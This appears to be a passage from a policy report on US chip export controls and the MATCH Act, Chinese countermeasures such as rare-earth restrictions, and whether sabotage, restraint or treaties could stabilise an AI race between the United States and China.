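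American officials would have to start negotiating with allies as soon as the bill became law. Within 150 days they would either certify to Congress that every supplier country had adopted matching controls or name the countries that had not. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. The United States would then apply its own controls to machines, parts and servicing from the countries it had named.

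The bill would do this mainly through an expanded foreign direct product rule. Ordinarily, American parts bring a foreign product bound for China under US law only if they make up more than a quarter of its value. The bill lowers that share to zero. It also covers any machine containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology, and nearly every modern machine contains one.

A claim of authority is hard to enforce against a factory in the Netherlands, so the bill also lets officials restrict what foreign companies do with American components. For example, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego for DUV machines. The US government could allow Cymer to ship them to the Netherlands only for machines that will not go to China. This would be a more believable threat than cutting ASML off from all American technology, because American chipmakers need ASML's machines.

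### From the House bill to the defence bill

The Senate received its own version on 13 April, and a week later the sponsor of the House bill offered a softer replacement.

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House replacement, 20 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to comply | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| What brings in US law | Officials cannot certify that all allies have complied | Officials certify that diplomacy with a particular ally has failed | Officials cannot certify that all allies have complied |
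| Servicing at restricted factories | Licence required and always refused | Licence required and always refused | Licence required |
| Expiry | Five years | None | Five years |

The House and Senate bills differ in substance, though ChinaTalk considers them identical apart from the Senate's friendlier tone. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) calls an agreement reached with "positive incentives" the best path. Before using American law against an ally, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy and that more delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could hesitate to certify this. The House bill leaves less discretion, because American law would apply automatically if officials could not certify that every ally had complied.

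The Senate bill also exempts any type of tool that it does not list by name if China can make enough comparable ones to meet 75 percent of demand from the restricted countries. Banning goods that China can replace would gain little, and allies would lose sales.

The replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gave allies up to 300 days and turned the mandatory refusal of export licences into a presumption of refusal. It no longer named Huawei and Hua Hong, though it still covered any advanced fab they had in China, and it kept the ban on DUV immersion machines. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes the removal of restrictions to objections from allies and American technology companies.

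IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on the morning of 8 December that Congress might delay the measure, but the text of the defence bill that appeared that evening included it. The Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that the bill names ASML's DUV immersion machines and advanced equipment for bonding stacked chips. The bill gives the Commerce Department 150 days to write the rules and extends American controls to the equipment of allies that do not keep pace with them. Foreign-owned plants in China remain exempt. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the equipment restrictions were weaker than in the original bill.

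The bonding equipment, which stacked memory depends on, puts more allies under pressure because some of its leading makers are South Korean and Dutch. If the president signs the bill in the second half of December, the 150 days will end in the second half of May 2027.

### Would a servicing ban stop Chinese factories?

Supporters of the act expect the servicing ban to have a greater effect than the ban on new machines, because China has already bought so many machines. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the act could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the machines would stop working within a year.

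Chipmaking tools need constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to adjust machines and replace worn parts. The lasers in DUV lithography machines wear out, and a fab loses output as soon as one of these machines stops working. Suppose lithography limits a fab's production and its machines run 90 percent of the time. If poor maintenance cut that to 70 percent, the fab would lose about 22 percent of its output. Such a loss would hurt SMIC more than most chipmakers, because it prints each fine layer in several passes, which already takes a lot of machine time.

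However, ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop. Most of the engineers who service these machines are Chinese and live in China, so the fabs could hire them if their employers had to leave. Parts would be harder to replace than engineers, but the Beijing company RSLaser makes light sources, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copied parts. It is also unclear whether the act would stop Cymer and its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton from delivering lasers that somebody else installs. Chinese tools for etching and depositing films are already close to what advanced chips require. Lithography is the exception, and ChinaTalk thinks losing ASML's machines could stop advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years.

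After Boeing and Airbus stopped supporting their aircraft in Russia in 2022, Russian airlines kept most of them flying with parts from grounded planes and middlemen abroad. Chinese fabs would have a harder time doing the same with immersion machines, since far fewer companies own them than own airliners and the market for used parts is much smaller, but they would have months of warning in which to stock up. Most likely, the fabs would produce less and spoil more chips, and both problems would grow as their stocks of parts ran down. That would still slow China during the years when Epoch AI expects Huawei to be shortest of memory.

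Critics also expect the ban to push China to replace foreign tools sooner. CNAS replies that the present arrangement already helps China do this, because Chinese engineers learn from foreign companies by buying and maintaining their machines. That is a good argument for ending servicing, but it also supports ChinaTalk's doubts, because the more those engineers have already learned, the less the fabs would need ASML.

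### Dutch objections and European countermeasures

ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The company declined to comment to Reuters on the scaled-back bill. According to Boero's *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act* (2026), it had decided by 9 December to oppose the act publicly. It fears knock-on effects throughout the chip industry.

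The Dutch government has called the act unacceptable because it extends American rules beyond American borders. In letters to parliament, linked in a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article, the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, said that countries should be responsible for their own export controls. The Dutch object to the United States making the decision for them, so they could still choose to restrict more machines themselves. A public deadline makes that harder, because any new Dutch control would look like obedience to the United States.

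Germany has a stake too, since the act covers components, and the German company Zeiss makes the optics in ASML's machines. A dispute over the act could therefore involve the European Union as well as the Netherlands.

The EU has two laws designed for disputes like this. One, the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, applies when a foreign country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. A deadline for the Netherlands to rewrite its export controls fits that description closely. The EU could respond with tariffs or limits on American firms' access to public contracts. But the European Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether it is coercion. If the EU waited for the American bill to become law, it would probably decide after the 150 days had ended.

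The older law is the blocking statute of 1996, which forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. It has worked poorly. The EU extended it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they had more to lose in the United States. A Dutch order to keep servicing machines in China would put ASML in the same position, and the company would probably choose its American suppliers and customers.

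Supporters accept that the act would harm relations with allies. CNAS calls the diplomatic damage "real but justified" and argues that one more firm action is unlikely to break alliances that have already survived several shocks. ChinaTalk agrees, ranking the damage well below that from American threats to annex Greenland or leave NATO. But this reasoning could excuse every new demand, since no single demand is likely to break an alliance. Allies that have just been through several shocks may also have less patience for the next one.

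CNAS argues more convincingly that allies resent Washington for wanting their firms to give up Chinese revenue while American firms can still sell some advanced AI chips to China. A firm that gives up its Chinese customers today may also find next year that Washington has changed its policy.

### The Soviet gas pipeline

The United States tried something similar in 1982. The Soviet Union was using European loans and equipment to build a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan forbade American firms to supply the project. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European firms that made equipment under American licences.

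The European allies refused to comply. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors. Britain told its companies to honour their contracts, although Margaret Thatcher was Reagan's closest European ally. A Dutch court ordered another American-owned firm to fill its order. Washington penalised some of the companies but lifted the sanctions in November. Reagan said the allies had agreed to work on a common policy for trade with the Soviet bloc, though France denied making any such deal.

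ChinaTalk gives several reasons to expect a different outcome this time. Reagan acted suddenly, whereas the United States has been negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan for years. European governments saw the pipeline as vital to their energy supply, while the MATCH Act mostly threatens particular companies. Finally, it argues that the Dutch and Japanese have tacitly accepted American authority over chip equipment by letting Washington use that authority against smuggling through other countries. This last point is doubtful, because the Dutch may tolerate American action against a smuggler elsewhere and still object to American rules for ASML, as their protests suggest.

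The United States also has more control over the supply of parts now. General Electric had already shipped many of the pipeline's turbine rotors before the ban, and a French company had a licence to make more. There is no comparable alternative supplier for today's light sources. The closest substitute for Cymer is Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, and the act would put Japan under the same pressure as the Netherlands.

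Reagan lifted the embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, so American farmers were selling grain there in 1982 while he was asking Europeans to give up their pipeline contracts. Europeans complained about this much as they now complain about Nvidia's chip sales.

Reagan could also end the dispute on his own. If Congress enacts the MATCH Act, the president will have much less freedom to back down. That makes the threat more believable, so some allies may give in. But it could also make the dispute last years instead of months if they refuse.

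### How allies reduce their dependence

American pressure works only while foreign companies need something American. Each time the United States exploits that dependence, it gives those companies a reason to reduce it, though how quickly they can do so varies a great deal.

Encryption software was easy to replace. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption much like a weapon, and companies could freely export only versions weak enough to break. Foreign programmers knew the mathematics and wrote their own. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. They had cost American companies sales and had not kept strong encryption from anybody else for long.

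In 1998, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress used the annual defence bill to put commercial satellites on the list of controlled weapons. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded by offering satellites without controlled American parts, and some of them flew on Chinese rockets. But in 2013 an American supplier was found to have wrongly classified some of its parts, which meant the satellites had contained controlled technology. The European manufacturer gave up the product line. The case shows that a determined ally will try to design out American parts but can fail to find them all in a complicated machine.

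Lithography would be harder still. Replacing Cymer would not free a machine from the MATCH Act, because its chips would still be made with American tools. An ally could remove the legal basis for American control only by building a chip industry without those tools, which nobody has done. It could defy the law sooner, once its firms no longer needed American parts, but those firms would still risk fines and the loss of customers such as Intel.

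The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used access to American chips as both a threat and an inducement. It put countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners faced few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a near-total ban. Most other countries had a default allowance worth about 50,000 H100s through 2027, which they could double by signing an agreement with Washington on matters such as export controls.

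The rule also divided the European Union, placing ten members in the top tier and seventeen, including Poland, in the middle one. The European Commission objected on the day the rule appeared. Nobody ever enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how countries would have behaved under it, but NATO members did learn from it that Washington was prepared to ration their computing power.

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Although the order was addressed to an American company rather than to allies, ChinaTalk lists the loss of access to Fable, an Anthropic model, among allied grievances. A European bank or ministry that relies on an American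 model now has to plan for losing access to it for three weeks or longer.

Allied customers for American AI models can hedge against losing access far more easily than ASML can. They can keep a second model ready, including a Chinese one that they download and run themselves, or support a European developer. ASML gave commercial reasons for investing €1.3 billion in the French company Mistral in September 2025, but the money also strengthened an alternative to American suppliers. If Washington uses access to models to pressure allies, they may rely on American models so little after a few years that withholding access would have little effect.

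### Speed now or leverage later

A threat could speed up allied controls by several months. Japan needed nine months after October 2022 to adopt its controls and the Netherlands nearly eleven, so a 150-day deadline would save four to six months. If officials used the extra 90 days, the saving would shrink to one to three months. The replacement text from April allowed 300 days, which is hardly faster than the Netherlands was in 2023 without a deadline. These comparisons overstate the time a threat would save, because the MATCH Act's deadline period starts after years of talks, although those talks have not produced a servicing ban.

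Some simple arithmetic shows when such a gain is worth having. Suppose that pressure now gains the leader *G*, and that from year *n* onwards it costs *L* a year because allies have stopped depending on American technology. If each year counts for a fraction *d* of the year before, the total cost is

*L* × *d*^*n* / (1 − *d*).

Let *G* be 5, *L* be 1 and *d* be 0.9. If allies need four years to replace American technology, the discounted loss is 6.6 and pressure is a mistake. If they need ten years, the loss is 3.5 and pressure is worthwhile. Pressure breaks even at about six and a half years. Someone who expects AI to decide the military balance soon will give later years much less weight, which means a lower *d*. With *d* at 0.7, the loss is only 0.8 even if allies need four years.

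This example uses invented numbers, but it shows why the wisdom of applying the same pressure depends on the product. Allies would probably need well over six years to replace the American technology in lithography, so using that dependence now has little downside. Customers can replace a model or a cloud service much sooner. The MATCH Act's ban on machines is therefore easier to justify than its ban on supplying whole companies, which also covers ordinary goods that many countries make.

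The formula does not account for weaker enforcement by allies, which would begin at once. American officials cannot easily inspect a warehouse in the Netherlands or trace a spare laser from Japan through a dealer in Singapore, so they need willing help from local officials. A government that regards the controls as an imposition can comply on paper but put little effort into finding violations. Overriding allies works on large companies, which have too much to lose by disobeying, but it does little about small parts dealers, who matter more under a servicing ban.

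Washington could make its demand easier to accept without giving up the deadline. CNAS recommends that Washington tighten its own chip controls, so that American companies share the sacrifice it asks of ASML and Tokyo Electron. Ending H200 sales would cost Nvidia revenue and the US Treasury its 25 percent share, but it would also give the Dutch government a reason for restraint that it could defend in parliament.

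## How a rival answers a strategy of denial

The case for denial depends on China's response doing less harm than the lead does good. So far China has responded mainly by restricting its own exports, which has already led Washington to relax several controls. A rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind might turn to sabotage or force.

### Rare earths

On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons. The ban was China's most direct response to a chip control. China later suspended it, and has extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

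China's restrictions on rare earths have done more damage. Manufacturers need some of these 17 metals for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for each export of seven of the metals. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it could not get enough magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan.

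China introduced these licences in response to American tariffs, but Washington secured the magnets partly by loosening chip controls. In late May it stopped American firms from selling chip design software to China, and it lifted that ban about six weeks later, after Beijing agreed to speed up the licences. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in July that letting Nvidia sell the H20 again was part of the deal on magnets.

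In October 2025 China announced much wider controls. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists five more rare earths, along with processing technology and some battery materials. Copying the American foreign direct product rule, China also claimed authority over certain goods made abroad with its rare earths, even if these made up only 0.1 percent of a product's value. It planned to review applications involving advanced chips case by case.

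Trump and Xi agreed on a truce within weeks. China paused the October controls for a year and promised to curb sales of chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States cut tariffs and suspended its rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms. China's April licensing requirements remain in force. According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), China has extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027.

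These concessions reduced the American lead in compute only slightly. The software ban was itself a countermeasure in the trade dispute, and the H20s that China had bought before April 2025 added fairly little computing power. The more serious harm is that Washington now has to consider the supply of magnets whenever it plans a new chip control. China renews its pause for two months at a time, so the threat to that supply persists.

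Retaliation also encourages customers to find other suppliers, just as American controls do. After China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, Japan reduced its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. In July 2025 the Pentagon became a shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. But new refineries take years to build, so China's leverage will be strongest in the next few years, which is also when many advocates of denial expect an AI lead to matter most.

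### Nexperia and the European carmakers

Retaliation sometimes falls on a country other than the one that imposed the controls. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips for airbags, lights and other car parts. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024 and extended the restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, including Nexperia, in September 2025.

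*The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) describes how the Dutch government then used Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia, whose Chinese chief executive lost his post. China then blocked exports of Nexperia's products. More than 70 percent of the company's chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging, so Volvo and Volkswagen soon warned that they might have to close factories. China eased the ban on 1 November, after the truce, but European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026. The Netherlands eventually gave up control of the company.

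The extent of Washington's role is disputed. The Dutch government denied acting because of American pressure, but court documents that Tan cites show that Dutch officials told Nexperia it might escape the American restrictions if it removed its chief executive. China retaliated directly against the Dutch seizure, and the American rule was at most one cause of that seizure.

The dispute still shows how China can break up allied controls. In the earlier game between two suppliers, joint restraint was worth 6 to each country and selling alone was worth 3. If China penalizes one of them by 4 for restricting sales, restraint is worth only 2 to that country, so it does better by selling. The ban fails once a single important supplier leaves, so China doesn't need to punish every supplier or the United States itself.

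Tan proposes that allies promise to retaliate together if China cuts off any one of them, for example by withholding machine tools and aircraft manufacturing parts. This could deter China, but it would require Japanese or American companies to give up sales over a dispute about Dutch car chips. These governments have struggled to agree even on controls that protect their own security. Compensating the country that China singles out would be simpler to arrange, since it requires money and spare stocks rather than a new embargo.

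### China's draft controls on AI

China has also begun to control exports of AI itself. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, whose export would require permission or be banned. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would cover models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents used by the armed forces or in critical infrastructure.

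For other models, the draft sets limits much as American chip rules do. According to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a model's core technology would need permission if training took at least 10^26 calculations, the model had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked among the world's ten best. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the size limit. So is Kimi K3, but its developer has published it, and the draft exempts technology that is already public.

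The draft targets companies that install an unpublished model abroad or transfer the technology or control of the business to foreigners. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. 荣 connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent developed in China by a company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Beijing ordered the parties to cancel the sale.

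It is unclear whether China's proposed revision of its export controls is retaliation. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the revision is routine and not directed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as part of the competition with Washington, but also cites the commerce ministry's concern about AI that can write malicious software. Companies have had to register some transfers since the day the draft appeared.

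The draft would do little harm to American developers, who depend far less on Chinese models than carmakers do on Chinese magnets. American developers would lose more if Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing their best models and methods. Chinese officials have talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. But under such limits, China would lose some of the foreign customers it has won by giving models away.

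### Why a rival might act early

All these measures are ordinary economic pressure, which a country as rich as the United States can bear. The more serious worry is what China would do if it expected the American lead to become permanent.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to get one's way "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. Against a country with nuclear weapons, this would require making the damage from nuclear retaliation bearable, perhaps by finding its missiles before they could launch or by shooting them down. Nobody knows whether AI could make that possible. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence.

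A rival doesn't have to be certain before it resists. Resistance is useless once the leader has a decisive advantage, so a rival that intends to resist has to do so before then. The leader's promise of good behaviour may not reassure the rival, which will have no way to enforce it later.

Some simple arithmetic shows what its decision depends on. Let *V* be what the rival loses if the leader gains a decisive advantage and uses it to destroy the rival's independence, and *q* the probability that this happens if the rival does nothing. Let *c* be the cost of acting, including the risk of war, and *s* the probability that the action prevents the outcome. The rival gains by acting early only if

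*s* × *q* × *V* > *c*.

The probability *q* combines three uncertainties: whether such an advantage is possible, whether the leader will get it, and whether the leader would use it in this way. If the rival puts each at 50 percent, *q* is 12.5 percent. With *V* at 100, *c* at 20 and an attack certain to succeed, the rival holds back. If it raises the first two to 80 percent, *q* rises to 32 percent and it attacks. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a leader's success can give a rival a reason to attack that it didn't have when the lead was small.

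### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this kind of reasoning against a race to build superintelligence, here meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. They argue that the assumptions that would justify a race also make it too dangerous to run, and they do not try to show that those assumptions are false.

They argue that an American who wants to race to build superintelligence has to believe two things. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a way to defeat nuclear deterrence and a sudden jump in ability, because other countries could keep up with gradual progress. The second is that governments care above all about survival and understand what superintelligence could do. Otherwise China would not be racing, and the United States would have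 no reason to hurry.

But if China's leaders understand all this, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival and may attack it. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid an attack and see a problem with each of them. If China failed to grasp the danger, the second assumption would be false. The project would use too much electricity, equipment and staff to stay secret. And if China held off because it expected to win, the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time to make its system safe. Spying makes the problem worse, because China could erase the lead by stealing the research and would have more reason to use force if it couldn't steal it.

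If the United States gets past this danger, it would have a system strong enough to defeat a great power's armed forces, so losing control of it would be a catastrophe. The sudden jump in ability that makes the military advantage possible would also leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the United States kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China, which would threaten the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

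Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that neither race, and that each would race only out of fear that the other will. They call this a trust dilemma. The countries' payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. This threshold is low because racing while China holds back is worth only 2. If that outcome were worth 9, the United States would have to think China at least 50 percent likely to hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever China did. People who support a race usually rate the dangers lower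 than Katzke and Futerman do, so they would give that outcome a higher value.

The paper gives an example in which racing makes sense. A government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the government does not. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. The argument against racing therefore depends on having a way to make the other side likely to hold back.

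It also applies to fewer policies than its title suggests. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, so their argument does not count against keeping China a chip generation behind. It does count against Amodei's hope of turning a temporary lead into a durable one, at least if that means reaching superintelligence well before China and using it to gain military superiority.

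### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state might not race for an AI lead if it fears that doing so would provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

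Hendrycks and colleagues share Katzke and Futerman's fear that one country's bid for superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. They therefore expect the rivals to try to stop the project, first through spying and covert sabotage, then through open attack if those fail. Since large data centres are hard to hide or protect, each great power can expect its rivals to disable any project that seems likely to give it a "strategic monopoly". Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this is already the situation, and that it needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the danger.

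Sabotage could start a war by mistake, so one proposal is for governments to make clear which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. It also calls for building large data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough to tell an ordinary AI service from a dangerous project.

A country can still lead under this arrangement, and the paper favours competition in chips, military AI and the wider economy. But Hendrycks and colleagues think superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If this is right, a country that tries to make its lead as large as possible will eventually face sabotage.

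### Can a rival see the danger and act on it?

Deterrence fails if the rival notices the project too late. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether its computers are running a shopping service or developing a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead.

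A decisive advantage is most plausible if AI improves very suddenly, but then a rival may have only weeks to notice and respond. If AI improves slowly, the rival has time to act but also time to catch up, so it has less need to attack. A government that wants to be sure of stopping a sudden jump has to act before the jump begins, on evidence that will look weak to everyone else. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack.

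Sabotage may also achieve too little. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. An attack that delays a project by a few months leaves the leader's researchers and methods intact and gives it a strong reason to hide its next attempt. This corresponds to a low *s* in the formula. If sabotage works only half the time, the rival must be twice as worried before it gains by acting.

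Many critics also doubt that either side would carry out the threat. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looked harmless. Past cases mostly support them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither country they attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided not to. The Soviet Union didn't attack the United States during the four years when only America had the bomb.

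Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a government might run a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. But the missiles in Cuba were unmistakable, and American leaders could demand their removal and verify it. China would find it much harder to define a demand that an American company stop a training run, or to check that the company had complied.

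Deterrence by sabotage therefore seems less reliable than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. It probably would not stop a leading state determined to continue, but it could lead to war if a frightened government acted on a mistaken estimate. Quiet sabotage is more likely than open attack because it takes fewer resources and is easier to deny.

### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest ask whether the leader could keep its advantage and still convince others that it would not use it to destroy them, a policy they call restraint. Restraint is meant to lower the last part of *q*, the chance that the leader would abuse its position. If the rival is 80 percent sure of each of the other two parts, reducing that chance from 50 to 25 percent cuts *q* from 32 to 16 percent, and the rival in the earlier example no longer attacks.

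Such a promise is hard to believe because a penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that dominates the world. The people who make the promise may also change their minds or leave office, and Washington's reversals on chip sales will add to that doubt.

Merely spending money to show goodwill does not work, because a country that planned to dominate others would also pay to avoid being attacked first. A useful commitment has to penalize aggression itself or make it impossible. In Patell and Guest's model, a country bent on domination will keep its word only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination.

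Many of their proposals need only American decisions, but the stronger ones depend on other countries.

| Measure | Foreign help needed |
|---|---|
| Appoint leaders with a record of restraint | None |
| Give Congress more say over a first strike and over covert action | None |
| Set strict internal rules for government use of powerful AI | None |
| Train AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty | None to begin, but the rival must be able to check |
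| Keep American AI chips in a country that could seize them after an attack | A host country outside American control |
| Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | A rival able to inspect them and check that no others exist |
| Disable key American assets automatically after a first strike | Agreement on what would count as proof |

The measures in the first three rows are easy to adopt, and a later president could reverse most of them. A law on war powers would be harder to undo, but past attempts have failed in Congress. Keeping chips abroad is a more interesting idea because the United States could still use them remotely. They would have to be somewhere the United States could not easily recapture them, which probably rules out its closest allies. The United States would also have to trust the host not to pass the chips to China, so the scheme conflicts with the purpose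 of the chip controls.

Patell and Guest admit that even a package of these measures might not persuade a rival that was sure America would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. They expect restraint to work better on a rival that doubts this, since such a rival may need only a little reassurance. They leave open what several countries could do by making joint commitments.

### Would calm survive a larger lead?

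Supporters of denial can reply that none of this has happened. China has responded to the chip controls in place since 2022 with smuggling, subsidies and retaliation, but has not used force over them. The Soviet Union put up with CoCom's export controls for more than forty years.

Japan's response to the oil embargo of 1941 is the one famous exception. That summer the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, cut it off, and the British and Dutch did the same. Japan's leaders expected their stocks to last two years at most, and in December they attacked while their navy still had fuel. The comparison with China is loose, because Japan was already at war in China and faced no nuclear weapons, and because a navy without oil cannot sail, whereas chips that China already owns keep working. But Japan's leaders did reason that their position would get worse every month, so if they were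 going to fight, they should do it soon.

China's leaders do not appear to think this way about AI. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence. Beijing also stopped its companies from buying H200s, which would be a strange decision if it feared a decisive American advantage. The calm since 2022 may therefore show only that China does not expect such an advantage. It has little reason to expect one, since its models are only about seven months behind.

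If that changed, Taiwan would be the most likely place for a conflict. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war, because so many of the world's advanced chips come from the island. Denial adds to this risk because the fewer Taiwanese chips China can buy, the less it has to lose if a blockade stops production, while American companies would lose the source of nearly all their new AI chips.

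The danger also depends on whether the lead is growing. China faces no deadline to act if the lead stays at seven months, but if it grows each year, China's chance of preventing American dominance shrinks, and so does the value of waiting. The peace since 2022 is therefore fairly good evidence that China will tolerate a steady lead of some months, but weak evidence that it would tolerate the much larger lead that Sullivan set as the goal that year.

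## Whether a treaty can preserve a lead

In principle, a treaty could maintain the American lead with rivals' consent and avoid the leaks and retaliation that come with denying them technology. But many agreements between a leader and a follower would end the lead.

### What different agreements do to a lead

Two rivals could agree to freeze their AI at present levels, accept the same ceiling, fix the ratio between their levels, or merge their efforts into a joint project. Suppose the United States starts with seven times China's compute, and that compute grows 2.5-fold a year wherever a treaty allows it, which is the recent growth rate of chip sales.

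| Agreement | American lead in compute | What China gets |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | Stays at seven to one, worth about 25 months | The gap stops widening |
| Equal ceiling at the present American level | Gone after about 25 months | Parity |
| Fixed ratio of five to three | Falls to about 7 months and stays there | A larger share than it has now |
| Joint project | Gone once the project shares its results | American technology |

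China has an obvious reason to accept an equal ceiling or join a common project, but the United States would have to decide whether the agreement was worth giving up its lead. A freeze would preserve that lead, so China would be the side that needed a reason to agree. It would accept a freeze only if it expected to fall further behind otherwise, or if it feared continuing the race more than staying in second place. Fear of a decisive American advantage could persuade it, but if China expects its own factories to narrow the gap after 2028, it would do better to wait.

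A ratio leaves the most room for bargaining, because the two sides can set it anywhere between the present position and parity. But any limit applies only to what the treaty covers. If a treaty fixed only compute, better methods could still change which country had the best models.

### The naval ratio of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, they limited the tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the ratio 5:5:3, with 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. France and Italy accepted 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries also stopped building capital ships for ten years.

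Japan's naval planners had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, which they thought would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had just crossed the Pacific. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60 percent because he thought Japan would do worse without a treaty. The navy already took about a third of government spending, and Japan could not keep up with American shipyards. American codebreakers were reading the delegation's instructions, so Washington knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

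The United States also promised not to fortify the Philippines or Guam any further, and Britain made the same promise for Hong Kong. That left the American navy without a major base west of Hawaii, so Japan would be stronger in its own waters than its tonnage alone would make it. In return, Japan accepted similar limits on several of its islands. It also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans had wanted it to scrap.

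China would probably want compensation too, but limits on where the United States places its computing power would not prevent its use near China, because a data centre in Virginia can serve a fleet off Taiwan. The closest substitute might be access to chipmaking machines, which would shorten the American lead, or limits on American military AI near China, which would be hard to check.

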